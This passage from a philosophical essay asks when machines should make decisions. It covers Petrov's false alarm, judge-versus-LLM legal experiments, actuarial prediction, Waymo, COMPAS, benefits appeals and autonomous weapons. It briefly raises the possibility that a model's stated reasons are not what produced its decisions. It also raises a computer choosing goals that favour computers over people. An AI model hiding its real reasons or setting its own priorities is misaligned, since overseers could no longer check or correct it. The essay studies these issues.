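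But nobody trains a recruit on every factor either. It matters how well a person or machine handles cases unlike the ones they learned from, and machines vary in this. A classifier whose only outputs are "combatant" and "not a combatant" cannot report that a man is bathing. A general model that can describe the scene in words might well mention it. Experimenters could test whether the mention would change what the weapon did, so Moor's approach applies here too. Even if the machine passed the test, Wood and Rebera's complaint about opacity would remain. If nobody can see what the system took into account, nobody can tell whether it held its fire because the man was bathing or because he was wet and the camera registered him poorly.

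Wood and Rebera think commanders may sometimes use such systems. They treat a person's judgement as a finite resource that fatigue, overload and stress deplete and rest restores. A commander facing attacks on several fronts may do better to let an opaque system handle incoming missiles so that she can think properly about everything else. Their default is that she should not deploy it unless she would otherwise exhaust her judgement. Recognising that point also takes judgement, about both herself and the machine, which she should get to know much as a handler gets to know an animal.

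### Petrov's false alarm

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had to judge a machine in this way on the night of 26 September 1983. He was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow that received signals from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with the United States were very bad. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov's job was to pass a warning up the chain of command. He correctly told his superiors that it was a malfunction. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

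He gave several reasons afterwards. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense. The satellite system was new and he did not trust it. Ground radar showed nothing, although it could not yet have detected missiles so far away.

Each of these reasons could have been written into a program, with a rule to treat an alarm as doubtful if it shows fewer than fifty missiles and radar has not confirmed them. So Petrov's case does not show that judgement cannot be codified. But Petrov, unlike the software, took into account facts that nobody had told him to use, including facts about the software itself. Anyone can write the rule now because he has already worked out which facts matter.

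Petrov's decision depended on the stakes as well as on a prediction. He later put the chance of a real attack at about even, so the odds alone gave him no reason to choose either way. We can adapt the earlier calculation about the officer and the dark object to his case. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, and suppose that a false warning is *r* times as bad as staying silent during a real attack. Sending the warning does less expected harm only if *p* is greater than *r*/(1 + *r*). With *p* at one half, silence is better whenever *r* is above 1, which it very probably was. A false warning might have started a nuclear war. Silence during a real attack would have delayed the leadership's warning by some minutes, until radar confirmed the attack, and an earlier warning would not have stopped any of the missiles. On this reconstruction, Petrov was right even if he was quite unsure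 about the facts, because he judged the stakes correctly.

Petrov's reasons would have been just as good if the missiles had been real, but he would be remembered very differently. One success is therefore weak evidence of anyone's competence. Moor would ask for a track record, and nobody can compile one for nuclear attacks. Petrov thought that the other officers, trained to follow orders, would have reported an attack. If he was right, it helped to have him in particular on duty that night, because an ordinary officer would have passed on the machine's mistake. It is also uncertain what his superiors would have done with a warning.

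Moor wrote in 1979 that computers already played a part in decisions about launching missiles, and that people who use computers accept their output too uncritically.

### The same appeal before judges, students and a language model

Courts are a better place than missile bunkers to compare people with machines, because experimenters can give many judges the same case. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked 31 US federal judges to affirm or reverse a lower court's decision in a war crimes case, adapted from one at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The researchers made four versions of the file by varying whether precedent supported the lower court and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic, which has no legal relevance. Precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges affirmed differed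 by 45 per cent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that precedent would matter more. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention what the defendant was like.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports the reverse result for 91 students at elite law schools who received the same file. The law strongly influenced their decisions and sympathy did not.

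Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran then gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) reports that the model followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as the students had. Posner and Saran tried to make it behave more like the judges, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel would rule or telling it outright to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that the language model Claude drafted and they lightly edited, reports that even when GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

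Their 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used a more ordinary case from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters – Less Than We Thought* (2022). Sixty-one federal judges had 50 minutes each to decide which state's law governed a car accident. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other state. Judges who sat in Wyoming had to apply the law of the place where the accident happened, which is a *rule*. Judges who sat in South Dakota had to apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which is a *standard*. Klerman and Spamann took this state to be the one where both parties lived. They also varied which party was more sympathetic.

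The judges followed the law in 52 per cent of cases, and GPT-5 in all of them. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report on the follow-up, gives the scores of the other models that Posner and Saran tried:

| Decider | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
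| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

### Error or judgement

With two states to choose from, a coin toss would score 50 per cent. Posner and Saran nevertheless suggest that the judges' apparent weakness may be a strength, because people can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad result. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner made this point in an April 2026 lecture by asking, "Would you want law students to be judges?", since the students resemble the machines.

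The departures in the table cannot settle this alone, because GPT-4.1 departed from the law about as often as the judges did, and nobody credits it with mercy or experience. A departure counts as judgement only if it responds to something in the case and the person who makes it can say what that was and why it matters.

Some of the judges' departures from the law in the accident case may be defensible. Klerman and Spamann found that judges followed the law about 77 per cent of the time under Wyoming's rule and less than half the time under South Dakota's standard. Judges who were guessing would have followed it about half the time under both. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, report that judges under the standard tended to apply the older rule, the law of the place of the accident. In an earlier draft, Klerman and Spamann (2021) add that many judges awarded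 full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. A judge could defend that openly by saying that an injured person should recover all that she lost. A standard also gives judges some discretion, so a few of these "errors" may be lawful readings that the researchers did not share. The evidence is thin, however, because the 61 judges were spread over eight versions of the case, with seven or eight per version, and the difference between rule and standard was not statistically significant.

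The judges' decisions in the war crimes appeal are harder to defend. If the judges thought that a sympathetic defendant deserved leniency, none of them wrote it down. Either they did not know what was influencing them or they preferred not to say, and in both cases half of the definition of judgement is not met. In the accident case, neither judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party. This may be because people react more strongly to a war criminal's character than to a motorist's, but it weakens the idea that experienced judges generally soften the law out of humanity.

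Other research makes it still less likely that wisdom generally explains why judges depart from the law. Andy Wills, a psychologist, and his colleagues cite evidence that the order in which information arrives sways even judges in criminal cases. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted simple decision trees to individual judges' past decisions. Trees for one judge, Judge 16, got about 6 per cent of that judge's own cases wrong, but their error rates rose sharply on two other judges' cases, in some instances passing 50 per cent. So Judge 16 decided cases consistently, but differently from the other two. If judges depart from the law because they see what justice requires, they evidently disagree about what that is. Each may still be exercising judgement, but a defendant whose sentence depends on which judge he gets has reason to complain.

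Judges and students also differ in more than experience. Students have recently taken exams in applying doctrine, while federal judges have clerks to research points like the choice between two states' laws. Posner said in his lecture that the judges sometimes simply made factual or legal errors.

Textualists hold that judges should apply the ordinary meaning of the words a legislature enacted, and Kieffaber (2025) argues in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy* that they should welcome machine judges. Textualists consider any departure from the text an error, even a kind one. Legal realists, who think judges have always decided partly on grounds of fairness and policy, consider a judge who never departs from the text a bad judge. Posner and Saran conclude that whether the machine is the better judge may depend less on progress in AI than on this old dispute.

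The experiments show that a model can recognise a fact and still treat it as irrelevant. GPT-4o could describe what made the defendant sympathetic, and a conscientious judge might also have set those facts aside. Posner and Saran suspect that the model's behaviour comes from how developers make it. According to the French report *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, they point out that models learn from judicial opinions and textbooks that idealise judges as only ever applying the law, and that developers add guardrails of their own. If so, a developer could perhaps train a more lenient model, but the developer would then be deciding how much leniency defendants get.

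Posner's lecture also raised a difficulty for Moor's test. Where standards are fuzzy, Moor would assess a computer by its justifications, but Posner said it isn't clear that the reasons a model gives are what produced its decision. The war crimes appeal shows that people have the same problem, since 31 federal judges gave reasons that left out what had influenced them. Posner still wants a person to decide the close calls, even if the choice is little better than a coin toss, because other people can then dispute it. But anyone who disputed the judges' written reasons in the war crimes appeal would have been arguing about precedent, which had made no detectable difference to their decisions.

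## The argument that the better decider should decide

Moor proposed to judge a computer by its record and its reasons, and on some decisions a computer will beat the people who now make them. A short argument then favours handing over the power to decide:

1. A decision exists to serve certain ends. Drivers brake so that nobody gets hurt, and benefits offices check claims so that money reaches the people entitled to it.
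2. In some fields, a machine serves those ends more reliably than the people who now decide.
3. Nothing of greater weight depends on who decides.
4. So in those fields, the machine should decide.

The argument has force because worse decisions harm people. If a program misses fewer tumours than a hospital's radiologists, a patient whose tumour it would have caught can fairly ask why the hospital did not use it. Greater reliability is therefore a *pro tanto* reason to delegate, which means it always counts but other reasons can outweigh it. According to premise 3, no other reason does outweigh it.

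### Moor's three maxims

Moor considered three rules that would forbid handing some decisions to a machine, however good the machine was. He called them "dubious maxims" because each would sometimes rule out an arrangement with far better consequences.

One possible rule is that computers should not make any decision that people want to make themselves. Moor saw its appeal, since a computer that chose the order in which people put on their shoes would not make anyone better off, however competently it chose. But if a computer's diagnoses and treatments saved many lives, he thought this would outweigh people's wish to make those decisions themselves. This is convincing for doctors, whose pleasure in their work counts for little against a patient's life, but less convincing for patients. A woman can refuse an operation without claiming to know more medicine than the computer, and a better diagnosis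 gives nobody the right to operate on her. Spooner's demand that the robot in the river save the girl is similar.

Another proposed rule is that computers should not make decisions that people make more competently. Moor answered that some factory work and long space voyages are so boring or dangerous that sparing people from them is worth some loss of competence. If he is right, the claim that whoever decides better should decide is false as it stands, because people may hand over decisions they make better than computers do. It also matters who bears the loss. A factory owner who accepts a few more faulty parts bears it himself, but a benefits office that installs a worse program to spare its staff tedium harms the claimants.

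The last rule would forbid computers to make any decision that people cannot override. Moor imagined that computers drove far more safely than people, and that the accident rate rose sharply whenever people took back the wheel. There would then be a persuasive case for not letting them take it back. He asks for the record of the overrides themselves. That record matters because a driver who is much worse than the car on average might still improve safety if she intervened only when she saw something the car had missed. Even if no passenger can override the car, the city can still withdraw its permission for such cars, so people as a group keep control.

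Moor did accept one absolute limit: computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which of them take priority. His examples included human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth. People can check a computer's other decisions against these goals, but they would have nothing to check its choice of goals against. A computer with that power might promote the welfare of computers at the expense of people.

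Moor thought this limit would be a small burden, because people rarely change their basic goals. But it also covers priorities, on which many ordinary decisions depend. A machine that replaced the officer facing the dark object would need the weight *r*, and that number can't be derived from a general commitment to human life. If a program learns this weight from past shootings, the computer has in effect set a priority between two values, probably without anyone noticing. To respect the limit, people would have to choose such weights openly for each use, which is much more work than Moor suggested.

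### A century of formulas

The claim that machines can decide better than people is older than computers. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board on predicting which prisoners would break parole. As Recht (2025) describes in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Burgess took 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, and gave each prisoner one point for every factor in his favour. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five.

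Burgess also compared his formula with two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men. When the formula predicted that a man would keep his parole, it was right 86 per cent of the time, against 85 and 80 per cent for the psychiatrists. When it predicted a violation, it was right 51 per cent of the time, against 30 and 51 per cent. So its advantage was small, except over one psychiatrist's predictions of violations. But the formula made a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could mark a man as uncertain.

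Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected this and a dozen other studies in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He concluded that when a clinician and a formula have the same information and must choose among a few possible outcomes, the formula will do at least as well. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, later pooled the studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* found that across 136 studies the formula almost always did as well as or better than informal judgement. Many of these formulas were no more complicated than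 Burgess's.

Recht thinks formulas beat human judgement almost by definition, because of how researchers score forecasts. Suppose that 30 per cent of the prisoners with a certain record offend again. A forecaster who sees only the record must give all of them the same probability, *p*. A common scoring method counts the outcome as 1 if a prisoner offends again and 0 if not, squares the gap between *p* and the outcome, and takes the average. If *q* is the share who offend again, the average penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The best possible forecast is therefore the group's rate, here 0.3, which gives a penalty of 0.21. A table of past rates comes close to that forecast as long as the future resembles the past.

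A clinician might have a hunch that half of these men are safe, and put their probability of reoffending at 0 and the other half's at 0.6. If the hunch is worthless, his penalty is 0.30, which is worse than the table's. If the half he picked never offend again, it is 0.12, which is much better. So he can beat the table only if he knows something that isn't in it. Meehl's example of such knowledge was that a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, has just broken his leg. Meehl accepted that clinicians notice such things, but he wanted somebody to count how often they were right when they said a case was different, and to ignore them if they did no better than the table. Somebody could test Moor's drivers in the same way.

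Recht calls the contest rigged because it admits only questions with a few possible answers and data that a machine can read, and because it scores methods on average, although the people affected care more about their own cases. The restriction on questions is a real limit, and Meehl himself thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended ones. The complaint about averages is weaker, because a patient who has no idea whether she is an exception does best to choose whichever method is right most often. She does have a complaint if somebody could have seen what made her an exception, such as a broken leg, and the rules forbade them to look.

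### Waymo's record

Driving is the best current case for premise 2. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, publishes its own comparison with human drivers. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95 per cent fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

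These figures depend on how Waymo calculated the human crash rate. It used police-reported crashes and mileage from the areas where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on the kinds of street its cars use, which excludes freeways. It then gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since some streets are more dangerous than others. It also raised the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32 per cent that go unreported to the police. Without this adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about three-quarters lower, and the comparison for serious injuries does not include it.

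The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, which makes it the right comparison for judging whether the streets have become safer. It doesn't show that the car is better than a sober taxi driver, and Waymo says there are no public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers that would allow that comparison. Waymo also could not adjust for time of day. Its cars have driven too few miles for a separate estimate of deaths, and they operate in cities that get hardly any snow. They had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark at intersections, but 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

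None of these limits looks large enough to explain a gap of 82 per cent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body outside the company, also counted the crashes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, and found 64 serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. Premise 2 is well supported on the streets where Waymo drives.

### Mistakes that nobody sees

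Driving suits the argument unusually well because nearly everybody agrees on what counts as a crash, and a crash leaves evidence whoever was driving. Many official decisions, by contrast, prevent anyone from finding out whether they were right. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether he would have behaved well outside. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) point out in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that the same is true of borrowers who are refused credit, and of some health outcomes in patients who go untreated. An accuracy figure based only on observed outcomes can therefore overstate how well a program works.

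Suppose that judges release 600 of 1,000 defendants and 90 of the 600 offend again, a rate of 15 per cent. A program would also release 600, including 500 of the people the judges released, of whom 50 offended again. Its developer might announce a rate of 10 per cent, but this leaves out the other 100 people the program would release, all of whom the judges kept in jail. The program's total could be anywhere from 50 to 150, depending on how many of those 100 would have offended again. It beats the judges only if fewer than 40 of them would have, and nobody could observe this because they were in jail.

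One way to fill the gap is to assume that the people in jail would have behaved like released people with the same record. That works if the judges relied only on the record, but not if they kept someone in jail because of, for example, a threat to a witness in court that nobody wrote down. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes letting the program learn from the experts' decisions in cases where they consistently agree. The program then copies any mistake that the experts share, so it cannot be shown to decide better than they do in those cases.

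Liu and colleagues show that, for certain measures of accuracy and fairness, a researcher can sometimes build a replacement for an existing program that is more accurate for two groups of people, and no less fair between them, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. So a claim that a machine does better at bail or lending can be sound, but establishing it takes this kind of analysis.

### COMPAS and the choice of a target

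COMPAS, a commercial program, scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of offending again. In Broward County, Florida, officials used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people with their arrest records in the two years after they were scored. Its analysis, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, treated any score above "low" as a prediction that the person would offend again, and a new arrest as proof that they had.

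| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Scored above low, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Scored low, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those scored above low | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the program biased against black defendants because of the first two rows. The program's maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), defended it with the third. As *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) explains, the company argued that a higher score meant about the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) observes that the two sides disagreed about what fairness requires, not about how the program performed.

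A better program of the same kind would not have ended the dispute. Imagine two groups of 1,000 defendants, in which police later rearrest 500 people in group A and 300 in group B. A program flags 60 per cent of those who will be rearrested in each group, and 60 per cent of the people it flags are rearrested. In group A, it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40 per cent of those who are not rearrested. In group B, it flags 300 people, 120 of them wrongly, which is 17 per cent of those who are not rearrested. The program's flags are equally reliable in both groups, yet a person who will not be rearrested is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) credits researchers with proving the general result in 2017. Unless the groups have equal rates of rearrest or the program never errs, its scores cannot correspond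 to the same chance of rearrest in both groups while its error rates are also equal.

Premise 1 takes the ends of a decision as given, but here the parties wanted different things. ProPublica replied to Northpointe that the program might look fair to its customers, who were mostly judges, and very different to a defendant whom it had wrongly marked as a future criminal. Equal error rates are not an obvious ideal either. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates to measure fairness. One reason to agree is that a group's false positive rate depends on who else is in the group. If police began arresting another 700 harmless people from group A, and the program correctly scored them all as low risk, the rate of wrong flags would fall from 40 to 17 per cent, but the 200 people it had wrongly flagged would be no better off. The choice between these ideals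 is about which value takes priority, so by Moor's limit it belongs to people.

The program's target was also a proxy. Judges want to know who will commit a crime, but the data record who was arrested. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) warns that if police are more likely to decide unfairly that members of a minority have broken parole, a program can pass the usual fairness tests and still preserve that bias. Suppose that people in two neighbourhoods offend equally often, but police catch 40 per cent of offenders in one and 20 per cent in the other. Even a perfect predictor of arrests would rate residents of the heavily policed neighbourhood as twice as risky, so making a program better at predicting arrests would not solve the problem.

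Overall accuracy can also mislead. By ProPublica's counts, the scores were right for about 65 per cent of defendants. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in how ProPublica built its data had raised the share of people rearrested from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting it hardly changes the overall accuracy or the error rates in the first two rows of the table. But if only 36.2 per cent were rearrested, a rule that predicted no rearrests would be right for nearly 64 per cent, almost as many as COMPAS. Nobody would use that rule, because it never identifies anyone as dangerous. COMPAS does carry some information, since people with high scores were 3.5 times as likely to offend again as people with low ones. But ProPublica's data cannot show whether it serves the court's ends better than a judge does, because they do not include the judges' own predictions.

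### Records that stop being true

A decider's track record is evidence of how well it performs under similar conditions. Recht thinks the most worrying weakness of statistical rules is that populations change faster than people update the rules. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason. Medicine often doesn't, and he says some risk assessments go unchanged for decades although they stop working within years. The decisions can also cause the change, as when dishonest claimants learn which signs a fraud program checks for.

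People also do worse in unfamiliar conditions, but in fairly predictable ways. A careful driver from Phoenix who meets snow for the first time will probably slow down. A program's behaviour outside the conditions of its tests is harder to predict, because its mistakes need not resemble human ones. The software in Baltimore County mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, which few guards would have done. Waymo's results are good evidence about city streets in Phoenix or San Francisco, and weaker evidence about a winter in Minneapolis. Supporters therefore have to make the argument again for each new place, and from time to time for the old ones.

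### Who gets a mistake corrected

The same program usually decides every case, so its mistakes repeat. Among fifty officials, some would excuse the claimant who missed an appointment because he was sitting with a dying neighbour, and others would not. A program that does not recognise his reason refuses everyone who gives it, in every office and every year. The program may still make fewer mistakes overall. A mistake is also easier to fix once somebody finds it, because one change to the program corrects it everywhere, whereas fifty officials would each need to change their minds. But in a benefits office, finding mistakes often depends on appeals.

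Suppose that people and a machine each decide the same 1,000 valid claims.

| | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused at first | 50 | 30 |
| Share corrected on appeal | 40% | 10% |
| Corrected on appeal | 20 | 3 |
| Still wrongly refused | 30 | 27 |

The machine makes 40 per cent fewer mistakes than people in its first decisions, but after appeals it leaves only three fewer claimants wrongly refused. It also puts fewer people through a wrongful refusal and the wait for an appeal. If a slightly worse machine wrongly refused 40 valid claims at first, compared with 50 for people, and the same share of its mistakes were corrected, it would leave 36 claimants without their money, while people would leave 30. At these rates of appeal, the machine leaves fewer claimants wrongly refused only if it makes no more than 33 mistakes for every 50 that people make.

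The invented correction rates are plausible. When officials disagree, a refused claimant may hear of someone in the same position who was paid, which gives him grounds to appeal. If a program refuses everyone in that position, he has no such comparison. He may also be unable to find out which fact counted against him. He or the person hearing his appeal may assume that a computer doesn't make mistakes.

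The totals also leave out who the 27 are. The 30 people whom officials wrongly refuse may be scattered more or less at random, so that few of them suffer twice. The machine's 27 may be the same carers with the same unusual paperwork each year. Over ten years the machine would then make fewer lasting mistakes, 270 against 300, but they would all fall on 27 people. Someone who cares only about the total will prefer the machine. Someone who thinks it worse to refuse one person ten times than ten people once has a reason to prefer the officials, and three claimants a year is a small gain to set against it. (The example says nothing about invalid claims, and a program could cut wrongful refusals simply by paying almost everybody.)

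But the office has options beyond these two columns. If it let the machine decide first and ran appeals that corrected 40 per cent of its mistakes, only 18 people would go without their money. It would have to tell claimants which facts had counted against them, and have appeals heard by people who were willing to overrule the program. It could also let officials decide with the program's advice, though trials of such arrangements have often had disappointing results. Another objection to premise 3 is that a claimant may be owed a person's decision even when a machine would treat more people correctly, and counting mistakes can't settle that.

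## Decisions that may be wrong to automate even when the machine is right

One premise of the argument for letting the better decider decide is that nothing more important depends on who decides. Some philosophers reject this premise. They think a correct decision by a machine can be worse than the same decision by a person, because a machine has no moral motives, because using it can express contempt, or because nobody takes the decision on as their own. Moor's test does not help here, since these objections apply even to a machine with a perfect record.

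### The soldier who kills without caring

In 2015, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser doubted that software could reproduce moral judgement, but they also objected even to weapons that made no moral mistakes. They imagined a sociopath who joins the army of a country defending itself against invasion. He does not enjoy killing, but he never sees the harm he does as a reason to hold back. He likes following orders, attacks only lawful targets and never uses excessive force. They also imagined a racist who enlists because the war lets him legally kill people of an ethnicity he hates. He also obeys the laws of war. Many people would be uneasy about sending either man, although a conscientious soldier might have killed the same people.

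They thought the unease showed that motives can change what an act is. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, repeats an everyday example they used. Someone who gives Mary flowers to cheer her up is being generous, while someone who does it to make her boyfriend jealous is being spiteful, even if the flowers are the same. Their argument about weapons is roughly this:

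1. Anyone who kills in war should do so for the right reasons, for example because the target is a combatant and killing him helps to protect people under attack.
2. A machine cannot act for moral reasons, because nothing matters to it.
3. So when a machine kills, even lawfully, something is missing that a good soldier would have supplied.
4. This is a pro tanto reason not to let machines make such decisions.

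They accepted that other reasons could outweigh this one, for instance if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. Suppose soldiers would kill ten civilians in an operation and machines would kill seven. A commander who sent the soldiers for this reason alone would accept three more civilian deaths so that enemy fighters were killed by people with good motives. Few would defend that. The reason might decide the choice if civilian deaths would be equal either way, but nothing in the argument shows that it carries much more weight than that.

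Just war theory traditionally requires good intentions of the states that go to war, not of each soldier. Dombrovszki thinks it is enough for commanders to have the right intentions, because the chain of command makes them responsible. But the racist soldier's presence in the army is no less disturbing if his commander means well. Purves and his colleagues added that a police officer's motives matter even when she acts in her official role.

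Others question whether machines are so unlike soldiers. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* points out that a useful military robot would have to distinguish combatants from non-combatants, as soldiers do, and respond properly when people blame it. Such a robot would be sensitive to the same facts as a good soldier. But the sociopath can also tell a combatant from a civilian, and he lacks concern, so a robot's success at picking targets is no evidence that it has concern.

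The comparison between the sociopath and the machine is the weakest part of the argument. The sociopath is a person who ought to care and doesn't, and readers may also suspect that he would do something terrible if his orders changed, even though they are told he follows the rules. Neither point applies to a machine. Bullets also lack motives, and nobody objects to them for that reason, but Purves and his colleagues would reply that a bullet does not choose its target.

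This reply has a strange consequence, which they accepted. An ordinary landmine kills whoever steps on it. An improved mine might recognise soldiers and spare children, but it would be choosing whom to kill without the right reasons. The objection would therefore apply to it but not to the ordinary mine. They thought the improved mine's greater accuracy could outweigh the objection. But everyone it kills would also have been killed by an ordinary mine in the same place, so it is hard to see who has the extra complaint.

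### Whether driverless cars are wrong for the same reason

A driverless car may also have to make life-and-death decisions. Dombrovszki writes that Purves and his colleagues answered that cars have a peaceful purpose and rarely face a lethal choice, whereas a weapon makes such choices routinely. They were not very worried about whether this answer worked, and thought it plausible that no autonomous system was good enough to make morally serious decisions.

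Dombrovszki thinks the answer fails. He argues that the comparison should count only accidental killings of civilians, since combatants are legitimate targets, and that weapons are then only slightly worse than cars. This misses the objection, which also covered lawful killings. His stronger argument is that a weapon in a just war also has a good purpose, which is to protect innocent people and bring peace sooner.

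A better distinction is that the premise about right reasons concerns killing on purpose, which neither a car nor a driver does by braking too late. A driver in an emergency also seldom acts on a considered reason, because she brakes before she has had time to think, so little is lost when a car without motives does the braking. Even if the objection did apply, anyone who wanted to ban Waymo's cars because they lack moral motives would have to think such motives matter more than the 55 or so serious crashes that the cars appear to have prevented.

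### Whether a robot can respect an enemy

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow makes a different objection. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, accepts that autonomous weapons might become better than people at identifying some targets, such as ships, tanks and aircraft. He builds on an essay in which Thomas Nagel argued that whatever we do to another person intentionally, even in war, must be aimed at him "as a subject". A soldier who checks whether the man in her sights is a combatant accepts that he might have a right not to be attacked, and in this way recognises him as a person even if she then shoots him. Sparrow's argument runs:

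1. Even in war, people must treat their enemies as persons.
2. To kill an enemy and still treat him as a person, somebody has to make a decision about him that acknowledges his humanity.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects the target, nobody decides whether he should live or die.
4. So killing him in this way fails to respect his humanity.

This would explain why some viewers of *RoboCop* might find it worse for the robot to kill the boy in Tehran than for a remote pilot to kill him.

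Sparrow saw that the argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is a tool, the officer who launches it is the killer, and she must respect the people it kills. She does not know who they will be, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. Jenkins and Purves (2016), two of the three philosophers behind the sociopath argument, pressed this point in a reply also titled *Robots and Respect*, calling the contrast between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory". They add that if an army may send soldiers, and autonomous weapons would probably kill fewer civilians, sending the weapons is consistent with respect as people ordinarily understand it.

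Someone could respond by condemning cruise missiles and landmines too, and Sparrow notes that many people feel uneasy about them. But this would be an objection to killing strangers from a distance, whether or not a machine made the decision.

Sparrow's second argument treats the robot as a tool. The choice of a tool can itself express contempt, and he thinks that sending a robot to kill people treats them "like vermin". He compares this to mutilating a dead soldier, which causes no suffering but is still a war crime because it shows disrespect. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support Systems* quotes the military analyst Paul Scharre, who says that no legal, ethical or historical tradition gives combatants a right to a dignified death in war. Sparrow's comparison partly answers Scharre, since armies do recognise some duties of respect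 towards their enemies.

Whether an act shows contempt depends partly on convention, though. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that kill, but Horowitz found that Americans become more supportive when they think the weapons are necessary. Sparrow concedes that his case is weaker than critics of these weapons might like, but thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty against them. A bigger problem is that an army loses nothing by leaving corpses alone, whereas giving up a more accurate weapon could lead to more civilian deaths.

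Jenkins and Purves later moved closer to Sparrow's conclusion. With Skerker, they argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that soldiers give up their right not to be targeted, but only to other human beings. If so, a machine that kills a lawful target violates a right he still has, and whoever deployed it disrespects him. This would distinguish an autonomous weapon from a missile that a person aims. But it isn't clear why soldiers would keep this right against machines. A soldier might well prefer facing a machine that accepted every surrender to facing a frightened nineteen-year-old who did not.

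### Bearing the weight of a decision

In courts and hospitals there is usually more time to think than on a battlefield, and the decider already has duties to the person in front of her. The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that this makes a difference even if a machine always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. Her argument about the person whose case it is goes like this:

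1. Judges and doctors have duties to particular defendants and patients because of their roles.
2. When a decision will change someone's life, respect for her requires that a person who understands what it means for her should take it on as their own. This is what Susienka calls bearing the moral weight.
3. A machine cannot do this. It has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability.
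4. So if a machine sentences a defendant to life in prison, or refuses a patient a life-saving treatment, that person does not get the respect she deserves, even if the decision is correct.

The respect Susienka has in mind is what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which people deserve simply because they are moral agents. She argues that a machine can't show it just by treating everyone alike, because the defendant also needs the judge to see her as an equal in a vulnerable position.

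Susienka's view helps answer two of the questions that *RoboCop* raised. Murphy hesitates before he shoots, although this makes him no more accurate than the robots. Susienka thinks that people should not be unmoved when they make a life-changing decision about someone else, so she could value his hesitation for its own sake. She could also say that after Norton cuts his dopamine, Murphy lacks something a police officer needs, even if all his arrests are sound.

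Some of her arguments against machines are less convincing. She writes that people deserve a judgement about their own case and that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". But if 90 per cent of patients with a certain scan result have cancer, a patient with that result has learned something important. Like machines, doctors rely on what happened to earlier patients.

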